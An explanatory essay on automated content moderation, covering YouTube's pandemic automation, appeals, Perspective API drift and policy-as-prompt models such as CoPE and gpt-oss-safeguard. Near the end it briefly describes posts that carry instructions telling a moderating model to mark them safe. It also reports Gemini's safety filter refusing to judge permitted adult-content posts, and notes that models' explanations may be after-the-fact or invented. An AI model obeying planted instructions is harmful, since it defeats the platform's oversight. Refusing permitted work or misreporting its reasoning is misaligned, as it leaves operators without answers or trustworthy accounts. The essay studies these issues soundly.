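If the reviewers are suddenly unavailable, the platform has to handle the 51,510 posts in the middle without them. Removing them all would delete 48,510 harmless posts, and leaving them all up would miss 3,000 violations.

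### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube faced this choice in spring 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. Normally, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), software flags suspicious videos for people to check, and the reviewers clear millions of them every quarter. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could have removed only the videos they had time to check. Instead, it let software remove videos unchecked, knowing that some of them would be harmless.

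YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, up from 6.1 million in the first, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID*. YouTube described this in its post as more than double, but these figures show slightly less than a doubling. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software first detected 95% of the removed videos.

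YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than for other harms, and removals in these areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children. In effect, YouTube set a higher threshold for punishing a channel than for deleting a video. It issued no strike against the channel for a video removed without human review unless it had very high confidence that the video broke the rules.

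The main benefit of automation was speed. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, says that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. He took this as evidence that the harmful videos had little influence. But the figures include wrongly removed videos, so many harmless videos were probably also removed before anyone watched them. By September, YouTube was planning to give human reviewers a larger role again.

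### What appeals can measure

Appeals give some evidence of how many of these removals were mistakes. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that uploaders filed 325,000 appeals in the second quarter, up from 166,000 in the first, and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before. YouTube said half of the appeals succeeded, compared with a quarter in the first three months of the year.

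By YouTube's own judgment, at least 161,000 of the 11.4 million removals were wrong, or 1.4%. The actual rate is unknown, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and people who appeal probably have a better case than those who don't. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, YouTube would have deleted 5.7 million videos by mistake. The true number probably lies between 161,000 and 5.7 million, a range too wide to be of much use.

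Appeals are better evidence of how the error rate changed. The share of removals that uploaders appealed barely rose, from 2.7% to 2.9%, while the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. If the same kinds of people appealed in both quarters, YouTube made roughly twice as many mistakes per removal in the later one. The mix of people appealing may have changed, though, because uploaders whose channels received no strike had less reason to appeal. In that case, the comparison understates the increase.

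Appeals provide almost no information about misses, because someone whose forbidden post stays up has no reason to complain. To look for misses directly, Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unlabeled posts most similar in meaning to posts Bluesky had labeled, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. This isn't Bluesky's overall miss rate, because they chose the posts as likely misses. But none of these posts could have shown up in a count of successful appeals. A platform that measured itself only by appeals could improve its record by removing fewer posts.

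### The breast cancer post

An appeal can reveal a mistake only if the author learns of the removal, has some reason to think it was wrong and can reach someone able to correct it. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, an international breast cancer campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, although Facebook's nudity policy expressly allowed nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer.

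The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* traces the post's mistaken removal to Facebook's systems failing to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese. The classifier correctly detected nudity. Raising its threshold probably wouldn't have saved the post, because five photographs with uncovered nipples should score above any sensible threshold. The policy's exception depended on the picture's purpose, which a nudity score doesn't measure.

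The user appealed to Facebook without success. Possibly no one read the appeal, because the company had said that not all appeals would get human review. The notice cited Instagram's Community Guidelines, which listed some health exceptions to the nudity ban but not breast cancer awareness, so a user who checked them would have concluded that the removal was correct. Facebook also didn't tell users when software had made the decision. The company discovered the mistake only because the Board took up the case, on December 1, 2020, according to Meta. Facebook restored the post that month, after the campaign had ended.

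Facebook argued that the Board should drop the case because Facebook had restored the post, and that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine had removed it. The Board rejected the first argument and, in January 2021, ruled that the removal had been wrong. It accepted that platforms need software to detect violations but objected to software removing posts without adequate human oversight. It recommended telling users when automation is involved and letting them appeal to a person.

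The Oversight Board also recommended that Facebook regularly check a representative sample of its automated removals and publish how many it reversed after human review. The sample would include removals that nobody appeals, so it would give a much better estimate of precision than appeals can. The Board returned to this recommendation in *Breast Self Exam* (2024), another case under the same nudity policy.

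Meta improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in 30 days of early 2023, the improvement helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that its software would previously have removed. Using text as a second signal let Meta move particular posts into the review band without loosening the nudity rule or raising the threshold for every picture.

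### Meta removes less

In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. It estimated that one or two in ten of the millions of posts it removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed wrongly, excluding actions against large spam attacks. It would keep searching for illegal content and the most serious violations, but rely more on users' reports for milder ones. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before a removal.

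Meta estimated that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Appeals and restored posts also fell, which could mean that Meta made fewer mistakes or only that it removed fewer posts.

Meta measures misses differently, by having reviewers label samples of content to estimate prevalence, or how common violations are on its platforms. It reported little change in most areas, but on Facebook the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly a third to a half. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of sharing in March, and the rise in graphic content partly to more sharing and partly to its work on reducing mistakes, which is the trade-off one would expect from a higher threshold.

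Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's worldwide precision for the first time, at above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The estimate for December 2024 implied a precision between 80% and 90%, so the improvement could be large or small. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. This figure is much smaller than the error rate among removals because it also counts the posts Meta took no action on. With hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, a limit of 0.1% would allow hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

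The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish transparency reports twice a year, and Meta decided to publish its own reports on the same schedule from 2026. Majumdar and colleagues cite disclosures under the Act as evidence that platforms increasingly rely on automation. Readers may learn less about errors from these reports if they give only overall accuracy. At the low threshold, the platform in the worked example would report 95% accuracy, although about 85% of the posts it flagged were harmless.

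### How a filter drifts

A filter that works well in January can work badly by December because the company rewrites its policy, people change the way they talk, or engineers retrain the model.

When a company rewrites its policy, unchanged posts can become violations. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, rose slightly as a result. Loosening a rule lowers the rate, because some posts that used to count as misses no longer do. Meta's changes in January 2025 included loosening some of its rules, and the digital rights group EFF criticized the company for applying its new standard selectively and allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. Because the rules changed, Meta's prevalence figures from before and after that date don't measure quite the same thing.

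The measurement can change even when the rule doesn't. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity and graphic content on both Facebook and Instagram, largely because it had changed how it trained the reviewers who label its samples. The new labels may be better, but an outsider comparing two quarters can't separate a change in what people post from a change in how reviewers judge it.

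A filter can become less accurate as language changes, even if the company changes nothing. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, point out that ideas of what is toxic differ over time and between cultures. A classifier that nobody updates will keep giving words the same scores after their meanings change. If it starts to miss a new insult, no successful appeals will reveal the problem.

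Retraining on new examples is the usual response to changes in language, and it can also correct earlier errors such as high scores for identity terms. But retraining also changes the scores of old text. If a company uses a language model that reads the policy, it can change the rule by editing the prompt instead, though replacing the model can still change the verdicts.

### Perspective's changing scores

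Pozzobon and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, to measure the effect of retraining the Perspective API. The dataset's builders had scored the sentences with Perspective by 2020 and picked about 25,000 from each quarter of its scale. Pozzobon's team scored the same sentences again in February 2023.

| Perspective's score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
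|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

A site that kept deleting everything scoring above 0.75 would have removed about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020. Part of the drop probably comes from how the builders chose the sentences. Very toxic text is rare, so a search for 25,000 high-scoring sentences also turns up many that the old model overrated, and almost any new model would score those lower.

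Scores also fell for text that nobody had selected by its score. Researchers use the dataset to test language models by giving a model the first half of each sentence as a prompt and having Perspective score what it writes next. UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic, had an average worst-case score of 33.2% at publication. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output a few months later and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that could explain the difference.

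Changes like this can make a new method look better than it is. Researchers often compare a new method with the published scores of older ones to avoid rerunning them. If Perspective becomes more lenient in the meantime, the new method gets lower toxicity scores than the old ones for equally toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored everything with the same version, UDDIA looked worse relative to the older methods than it had in its own paper.

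They also rescored the toxicity results in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares language models. The share of output counted as toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. One OpenAI model climbed from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic share had fallen only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models barely moved, but the order further down depended partly on when the benchmark's operators had scored each model.

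The 2023 scores may well have been closer than the old ones to what most readers find toxic. Jigsaw could have avoided much of the trouble by numbering each version and keeping old versions available. Instead, it warned users that scores might change without notice and that it could not announce every update.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the API. Of these, 18 critiqued it and 83 mostly tested it, for instance as a baseline for other classifiers. The other 140 used it as a tool, 50 of them to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Some researchers treated any text scoring above a threshold such as 0.7 as toxic, often without reporting the threshold. Nobody can reproduce a result without knowing the threshold and the date of scoring.

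In some cases developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly removed harmless text in dialect, the model would have fewer examples of it to learn from, and the evaluation would rely on the same API that had misjudged the text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that, in practice, the field had come to define toxicity as whatever Perspective scored above a threshold.

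Jigsaw will close the service after December 31, 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool, and it offers users no help in moving to another one. Until then, researchers can rescore everything with one version, as Pozzobon and colleagues did. Afterward, they won't be able to check an old result or test an old threshold on new comments.

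Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores give researchers a fixed point for comparison but can't be used to score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its old models. Switching to another company's service could lead to the same problem. For example, OpenAI's moderation service uses a name that always refers to the latest model, so the model can change while the user's code stays the same.

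### Equally accurate models that disagree

A retrained model can behave differently even if the policy, labels and test score stay the same. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the model's last layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five models that performed worse than the published original and compared the classifications of the other 35, which were about equally accurate.

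At least two of the 35 models disagreed on 34% of the test items. This share grows with the number of models, because an item counts even if only one model differs from the rest. On average, a pair of models disagreed on about 8% of items. Where there was any disagreement, the typical split was about 5 models against 30. Gomez and colleagues compare these decisions to a judge flipping a coin, which overstates the randomness of a six-to-one split.

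If a platform replaced its model with one that scored the same, about 8% of verdicts would still change. The share would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because Gomez and colleagues used datasets built to be difficult. The original model was right on only 58% to 68% of the items in three of the four datasets. But even a 1% change would affect 10,000 of every million posts. A second classifier, trained on Jigsaw's data, gave similar results, with pairs of models disagreeing on an average of 7% of verdicts.

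Some of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity, since the models disagreed more often on items that had also divided human annotators. But they also disagreed on items that every annotator had judged the same way, and an unclear policy is unlikely to explain those cases. The first group of models disagreed somewhat more often about attacks on LGBTQ people (35% of items) than about attacks on women or men (about 30%). The models trained on Jigsaw's data disagreed more than twice as often about racist text as about attacks on women or men.

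Gomez and colleagues argue that a removal that depends on a random seed violates the author's right to a rule-based decision, even if the verdict is correct. Human moderation also involves chance, since two reviewers may read the same guideline differently and the user cannot choose which of them gets the post. But the user can ask for a second reviewer, and a disagreement between reviewers can expose a gap in the guidelines. A platform that runs a single model sees only one verdict and cannot know that an equally good model would have decided differently.

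A platform can find these items by training several models and comparing their verdicts. Taking a majority vote makes the verdicts more stable but requires running every model on every post. A platform can use less compute by running a second model only on posts that the first would remove, and sending them to reviewers when the two disagree. This would catch some arbitrary removals but no arbitrary misses. Before switching to a retrained model, a platform can also run the old and new versions on the same recent posts and have people read a sample of those whose verdicts changed. Comparing test scores is not enough, because two models can have identical scores but make mistakes on different people's posts.

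## Language models that read the policy itself

Editing a written policy has no effect on a trained classifier until someone relabels old posts and retrains it. A large language model, trained on general text, could avoid both steps. The platform puts its policy and a post into the model's input, or prompt, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. Palla and colleagues named this approach policy-as-prompt. If it works well, the filter needs no labeled training set, and a policy writer can change a rule by editing a sentence.

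Putting the policy in a prompt could make mistakes easier to correct. The Wikipedia study seems to have counted people who reported an insult as attackers. Correcting that would have meant revising labels in a set of 115,737 comments and training a new classifier. In a prompt, the correction is one sentence, such as "Quoting someone else's insult to report it is not an attack," but the model may not apply it as its writer intended.

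The idea grew out of work at OpenAI. In 2022 the company published a set of defined categories of undesired content and used it in the traditional way, to label examples and train a classifier. In 2023 it described giving a policy directly to GPT-4. Experts labeled a small set of examples, GPT-4 labeled the same examples from the policy text, and the experts studied the disagreements. When an unclear passage in the policy had caused a disagreement, they rewrote it and repeated the process. Chakrabarti and colleagues later used a similar process to find vague wording in their policies.

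A platform that puts its written policy in a language model's prompt still needs some human labels. Nobody can tell from the prompt whether the model will apply the policy as its writers meant, so the platform has to compare the model's decisions with human ones, as Palla and colleagues point out. But a test set can be much smaller than a training set. Majumdar and colleagues labeled 4,000 posts to test their models, while Jigsaw's workers labeled about 160,000 comments to train Perspective.

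### Fitting a policy into a prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, recommends that such a prompt have four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and a few short borderline examples. It also advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Most of this advice would also apply to reviewer guidelines.

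Policy length is a harder problem. According to the guide, OpenAI's models can give reasonable answers with a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but in early testing they worked best with 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words. Meta's policy is nearly sixty times as long as the top of that range. The guide suggests compressing each category to 300–600 tokens and warns that adding more policies to one prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

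Whoever compresses the policy must decide what to leave out. This is much the same work as that of the staff who turned Facebook's standards into rules, and it can introduce drift from the original policy in the same way. Policy-as-prompt removes the labeling and training steps, but a platform with a long policy may still have to translate it into a shorter version.

### Opposite labels for the same post

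A model that receives a policy doesn't necessarily use it. It can judge a post by its general sense of what hate speech looks like and be right most of the time, because most hate speech policies forbid similar things. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their small moderation model, CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), in a way meant to make this shortcut fail. They call the method contradictory example training, and it has five steps:

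1. Write a moderately strict policy on one subject, such as hate speech, and revise it until it is clear enough to meet the team's 0.9 agreement requirement.
2. Write four more versions, ranging from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing forbidden categories and exceptions. Word each version differently.
3. For some subjects, make three to five small variants of each version by removing a definition or a protected group and leaving the rest of the text alone.
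4. Label the same posts under every version.
5. Combine everything into sets of three (a policy, a post and the right label for that post under that policy) and train the model on them.

The team produced about 15 to 25 policies for each subject where it carried out all five steps. The labels conflict on an invented post, for example, that reads "Nobody over 70 should be allowed to vote."

| Version of the hate speech policy | Label |
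|---|---|
| Forbids calls to take rights away from protected groups, including age groups | violating |
| The same text, with age removed from the list | not violating |
| Forbids only calls for violence against protected groups | not violating |
| Forbids any negative generalization about protected groups, including age groups | violating |

A model that ignores the policy must give the same answer all four times, so it can get at most two right. In general, if a post violates a share *p* of the policies, such a model's accuracy on that post is at most max(*p*, 1 − *p*). For a post that violates 9 of 15 policies, the limit is 60%.

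Only posts whose labels differ between versions train the model to use the policy text. An explicit death threat aimed at an ethnic group probably violates nearly every version and a cake recipe violates none, so the model can label both correctly without using the text. A model could also learn to notice how strict a policy sounds and flag more posts under the stricter ones, without following the details. The small variants in step 3 make this harder because they change one group or definition and keep the tone the same, but the team did not make them for every subject.

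### CoPE's scores

Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. CoPE answers only 0 or 1 and gives no reasons. The team tested it on posts and policy versions kept out of training, and compared it with GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that they estimate is about a hundred times larger.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
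|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

These are strong results for a model that fits on one graphics processor, but the comparison favors CoPE. The team's labels came largely from its GPT-4 labeling tool, and people corrected some of them. Unlike GPT-4o, CoPE had been trained to match labels made this way. Ethos is probably the fairest comparison because other researchers labeled it, and the two models tied on it.

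The test and training policies were also variants of the same starting policies, so the scores don't show how CoPE would handle a policy from an outside author with an unfamiliar structure. The team says it evaluated seven subjects but gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales.

Harassment is clearly the weakest category. CoPE missed more than a fifth of the posts that were harassment under the policy, and almost a third of the posts it flagged were not. GPT-4o did much worse because it flagged almost no posts, with a recall of 0.17. Chakrabarti and colleagues couldn't say whether their data were inconsistent or harassment is hard to judge. The subject's difficulty is probably part of the reason, because judging harassment can depend on the history between two people, which rewording a policy can't supply. Facebook's reviewers also lacked that history when they judged bullying.

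### OpenAI's open models

In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for the same purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Anyone can download them. Unlike CoPE, they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each prompt contained several policies. A model got credit for a text only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy.

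| Model | Texts judged rightly under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the safeguard training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the safeguard training | 32.1% |

The 46.3% score is lower than the model's accuracy on a single policy would be, because the model has to get every policy in the prompt right for a text to count. If the prompt held ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3%. With five policies, it would need to be right 85.7% of the time on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy per policy. The comparison between models is more useful. Training the larger model to apply supplied policies raised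 its score by almost 14 percentage points.

On the test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 taxonomy, both new models reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, they scored 0.79 and 0.80, slightly below GPT-5's 0.81.

OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. The report is somewhat more credible because OpenAI is promoting gpt-oss-safeguard. It is also plausible, since someone who labels 30,000 posts makes thousands of small decisions about cases that no policy mentions, and a classifier can learn from them. Palla and colleagues add that a large labeled set dilutes individual mistakes, while a prompt has to convey everything through its wording.

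### ModerationBench

CoPE's and OpenAI's tests measure how well a model applies policies to prepared examples. In September 2026 Majumdar and colleagues published ModerationBench, which they describe as the first test to compare general-purpose models directly with a live platform's moderation. They collected 1.14 billion posts from Bluesky between March and December 2025, along with the platform's moderation labels, and drew four sets of 1,000 posts.

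| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts with a Bluesky label, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabeled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified organizations, such as universities and news outlets | 0% |

Many posts contain pictures, so the researchers used models that can process both images and text. They chose ten models with public weights and two commercial ones, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They tested each model with four versions of Bluesky's policy: short definitions of the labels, the definitions with the reasons behind the rules, the definitions with detailed enforcement rules, and all three together.

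With only the definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the reasons behind the rules helped less. The detailed rules probably helped because a model given only a one-line definition of "rude" applies its own standard of rudeness. The rules allow, for example, crude language that expresses excitement or exasperation and doesn't attack anyone. Perspective had no such instruction when it scored "Holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83.

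The same researchers wrote up these rules and labeled the posts, so some of the improvement may come from the rules and labels reflecting the same reading of Bluesky's policy.

With all three parts of the policy, the results on random posts were as follows.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (public weights) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
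| Qwen 3.5 (public weights) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

All four models reached an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated posts and between 0.77 and 0.83 on the near-moderated ones, and none flagged a safe post. They found many violations that Bluesky had missed. But the best model missed a third of the unsafe random posts, and nearly half of the random posts it flagged were harmless. A platform could use such a model to choose posts for human review, but it would be a poor choice for deleting posts without that review.

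The comparison is also a little unfair to Bluesky, because its human moderators can't read every post, whereas the models in the experiment did. The moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats, while Bluesky's software checks pictures and applies fixed thresholds to the scores, such as 0.90 for sexual activity.

### How much did Bluesky miss?

The recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's own system doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Majumdar and colleagues report in their description of the four sets that reviewers judged 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts unsafe (27 posts) and that Bluesky had flagged 0.6% (6 posts). Every flagged post was unsafe, so recall should be 6/27, or 0.22, and F1 should be 0.36.

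The results tables imply different counts. A recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22 fit 24 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky caught 3, and the percentages fit a total of 988 posts, not 1,000. Apparently 12 posts dropped out before the final analysis, including three unsafe posts that Bluesky had caught. The paper doesn't mention this.

The missing posts weaken the paper's headline claim that the best model nearly triples the F1 of the deployed system. Putting the three posts back raises Bluesky's F1 to 0.36. Gemini's F1 would go from 0.60 to about 0.64 if it caught all three, or 0.57 if it caught none, assuming it flagged none of the other missing posts by mistake. Gemini would then score 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as Bluesky, a clear lead but well short of triple.

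Both recall estimates are rough. With 3 catches out of 24, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. Bluesky's perfect precision is based on three posts, or six at most. There is still good evidence that Bluesky misses most violations.

### Instructions or examples

Legal systems can guide judges with written codes or with earlier rulings, and Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches in moderation. Instead of the detailed rules, they gave models the short label definitions and ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, along with ten safe posts. They chose the posts at random, by picking the most typical ones for each label, or by finding those most similar to the post under review.

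The most typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, almost the same as with the written rules. GPT-5.6 also scored about the same with either (0.42), while Gemma 4 dropped from 0.52 with the rules to 0.47 with the examples. The other models with public weights dropped more.

Using examples was also much more expensive. Judging all 4,000 posts with the full written policy cost $41 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6. With typical examples, it cost $113 with Gemini and $2,001 with GPT-5.6. Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own machines, became more than six times slower with examples.

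The most similar earlier cases were the worst guide for the models, although courts often rely on such cases. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Wrong flags for rudeness rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. The researchers suggest that the similar examples led models to match superficial words and images.

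The choice of examples probably encouraged this. For a harmless post with a swear word, the most similar moderated posts would be rude posts with swear words. The safe examples came from organizations such as universities and government bodies, which seldom swear. The prompt therefore contained swearing almost only in posts labeled as violations, much as Perspective's training comments had contained "gay" mostly in insults. This skew produced the same kind of shortcut within a single prompt, without permanently changing the model.

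A model given examples of past moderation decisions also picks up the platform's mistakes. Reviewers judged that about one in six of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe, so some of the precedents were wrong under the written policy. Gemma 4 judged 27 moderated posts safe when given written rules but unsafe when given examples. Human reviewers judged 22 of them safe.

Earlier cases may be more useful for testing a prompt than for steering a model. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a library of difficult real cases, such as satire and local cultural references, to find where a policy prompt fails.

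### Would a reworded policy give the same verdicts?

Critics of policy-as-prompt doubt that the written policy controls the verdicts as closely as it seems to. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this with 2,115 short playlist requests that users had typed into a music service and moderators had labeled. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several forms, including a concise one, a verbose one, one with altered punctuation and one arranged in sections and bullet points.

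The arranged version was the most accurate and the verbose one the least. The concise version and the one with altered punctuation were almost equally accurate (78.97% and 78.90%), but they led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. Gomez and colleagues saw similar disagreements when they changed only the random seed in training, but here a policy writer could cause them by editing punctuation.

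Majumdar and colleagues report more stable results. Adding the reasons and detailed rules to the prompt left 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts on random posts unchanged, and 96% of Qwen 3.5's. But nearly all random posts are harmless, and a model can easily keep passing them. The 4–5% of verdicts that changed represent 40 or 50 posts, more than all the unsafe posts in the set. Majumdar and colleagues also added information, which should change some verdicts, whereas Palla and colleagues reworded the same information, which should change none.

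A post can also interfere with the verdict by containing instructions to the model, such as a line telling it to mark the post as safe. Word lists aren't vulnerable to this. OpenAI ran a related test in which a user's message was written to make the model print a phrase that its main instructions had forbidden. These attempts failed 73% of the time against the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 51% against the smaller one, compared with 78% and 64% for their respective base models. The test involved chat, not moderation, so the rate for posts could be quite different.

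### Who controls the rules?

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that putting rules in a prompt can't guarantee that a model will enforce them. Their short position paper contains no experiments. One of their reasons is that the company that makes the model puts its own instructions above the platform's, and the model is supposed to follow the company's instructions when the two conflict.

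ModerationBench shows outside control from a separate filter rather than from competing instructions. Google's safety filter blocked some posts before Gemini could judge them. The filter blocked at most 0.7% of the moderated posts when the prompt contained written rules, but 11.4% in the tests with examples, which were often sexually explicit. Most of the blocked posts that the researchers broke down by label were sexual or showed nudity. A platform that relied on Gemini to sort adult content would get no answer on some of the posts it most needed to check. GPT-5.6 and the models with public weights refused nothing in the researchers' tests.

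Neumann and colleagues also worry about communities that govern themselves. Volunteer moderators argue about difficult posts, and the rules change as a result. If a model decides these cases, the volunteers lose practice, and the community loses an occasion to revise its rules and may start writing them to suit the model. Palla and colleagues have the same concern about large platforms, where staff might replace a rule that depends on context with a simpler one that a model applies consistently.

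CoPE's policies partly support this fear, since its team avoided rules that depend on an author's intent. But the pressure is older than language models. Facebook had already looked for rules that its human reviewers would all apply the same way.

The defenders have a good answer on who gets to write the rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that a small forum can't afford thousands of labels or a machine learning team, so until now it has had to accept a large company's idea of what is toxic. With a model like CoPE, its members can write their own policy, try it on old posts and change it the same day. The volunteers could then argue about the text of the rule as well as single posts. Whether they would keep having those arguments depends on how the community uses the model, and none of these studies observed a community using one.

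Responsibility is harder to assign when a prompted model gets a post wrong, because the cause could be the policy's wording, the model's reading of it or both. Palla and colleagues warn that an auditor may not be able to tell which, and they propose recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators, because a model can't be held accountable for its decisions. Users could then still appeal to a person, but a reviewer with ten seconds per post may accept whatever the model decided.

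### Does reading the policy remove shortcuts?

Putting a policy in the prompt doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. Llama Guard 4, a Meta model trained to enforce a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts when it used that list. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy instead, its F1 rose only to 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44 with the same policy. Llama Guard often failed to flag rude posts and nudity even though the policy defined both as violations, apparently because it still relied largely on its earlier training.

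Training a model to accept any policy can help, as gpt-oss-safeguard's gains over its parent models show, but it doesn't always work. Shieldstral, a small Mistral model trained this way, flagged 34% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy. It caught nearly all the unsafe ones, but 93% of its flags were wrong. The researchers asked it a separate question for each of ten kinds of harm and flagged the post if any answer was yes, which gave it ten chances to flag a safe post by mistake.

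The models' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached a verdict. Majumdar and colleagues split Bluesky's policy into 177 rules and asked models to quote the ones behind their verdicts on the moderated posts. Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the rules, Qwen 3.5 never quoted 47.5%, and the two commercial models were in the same range. This doesn't prove that the models ignored those rules, because the policy also covers spam, copyright, fake accounts and other subjects that had little to do with the nine kinds of harm in the test.

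A more serious reason for doubt is that the researchers asked for the quotations after the model had given its verdict, so it could have reached that verdict on other grounds and then found a passage that fit. In many disputes, the policy has a passage to support either side. One post said, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie." Gemma 4 labeled it a threat and quoted the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe and quoted the protection for provocative political opinion.

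The reasoning a model writes before its verdict isn't fully reliable either. OpenAI warns that its models' written reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

Shortcuts can also survive in the classifiers that choose which posts a policy-reading model checks. Gemini cost about a cent per post in the ModerationBench tests, so checking all of the roughly 3.7 million posts Bluesky receives each day would cost nearly $38,000. OpenAI handles the expense of its Safety Reasoner partly by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose what it examines. If those classifiers have learned shortcuts, some violations never reach the model with the policy, though harmless posts they flag by mistake do get a better second check.

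The evidence so far suggests that having a model read the policy removes some shortcuts and hides others. It works best where the text directly contradicts the shortcut, as Bluesky's exception for friendly swearing does, and where the model has learned to follow such details. Where the policy is vague, the model relies on its older associations, and a quotation from the policy can make the result look principled. Perspective's score of 0.80 for "I am a black man" was obviously wrong, but a wrong verdict is easier to believe when it comes with a relevant rule.

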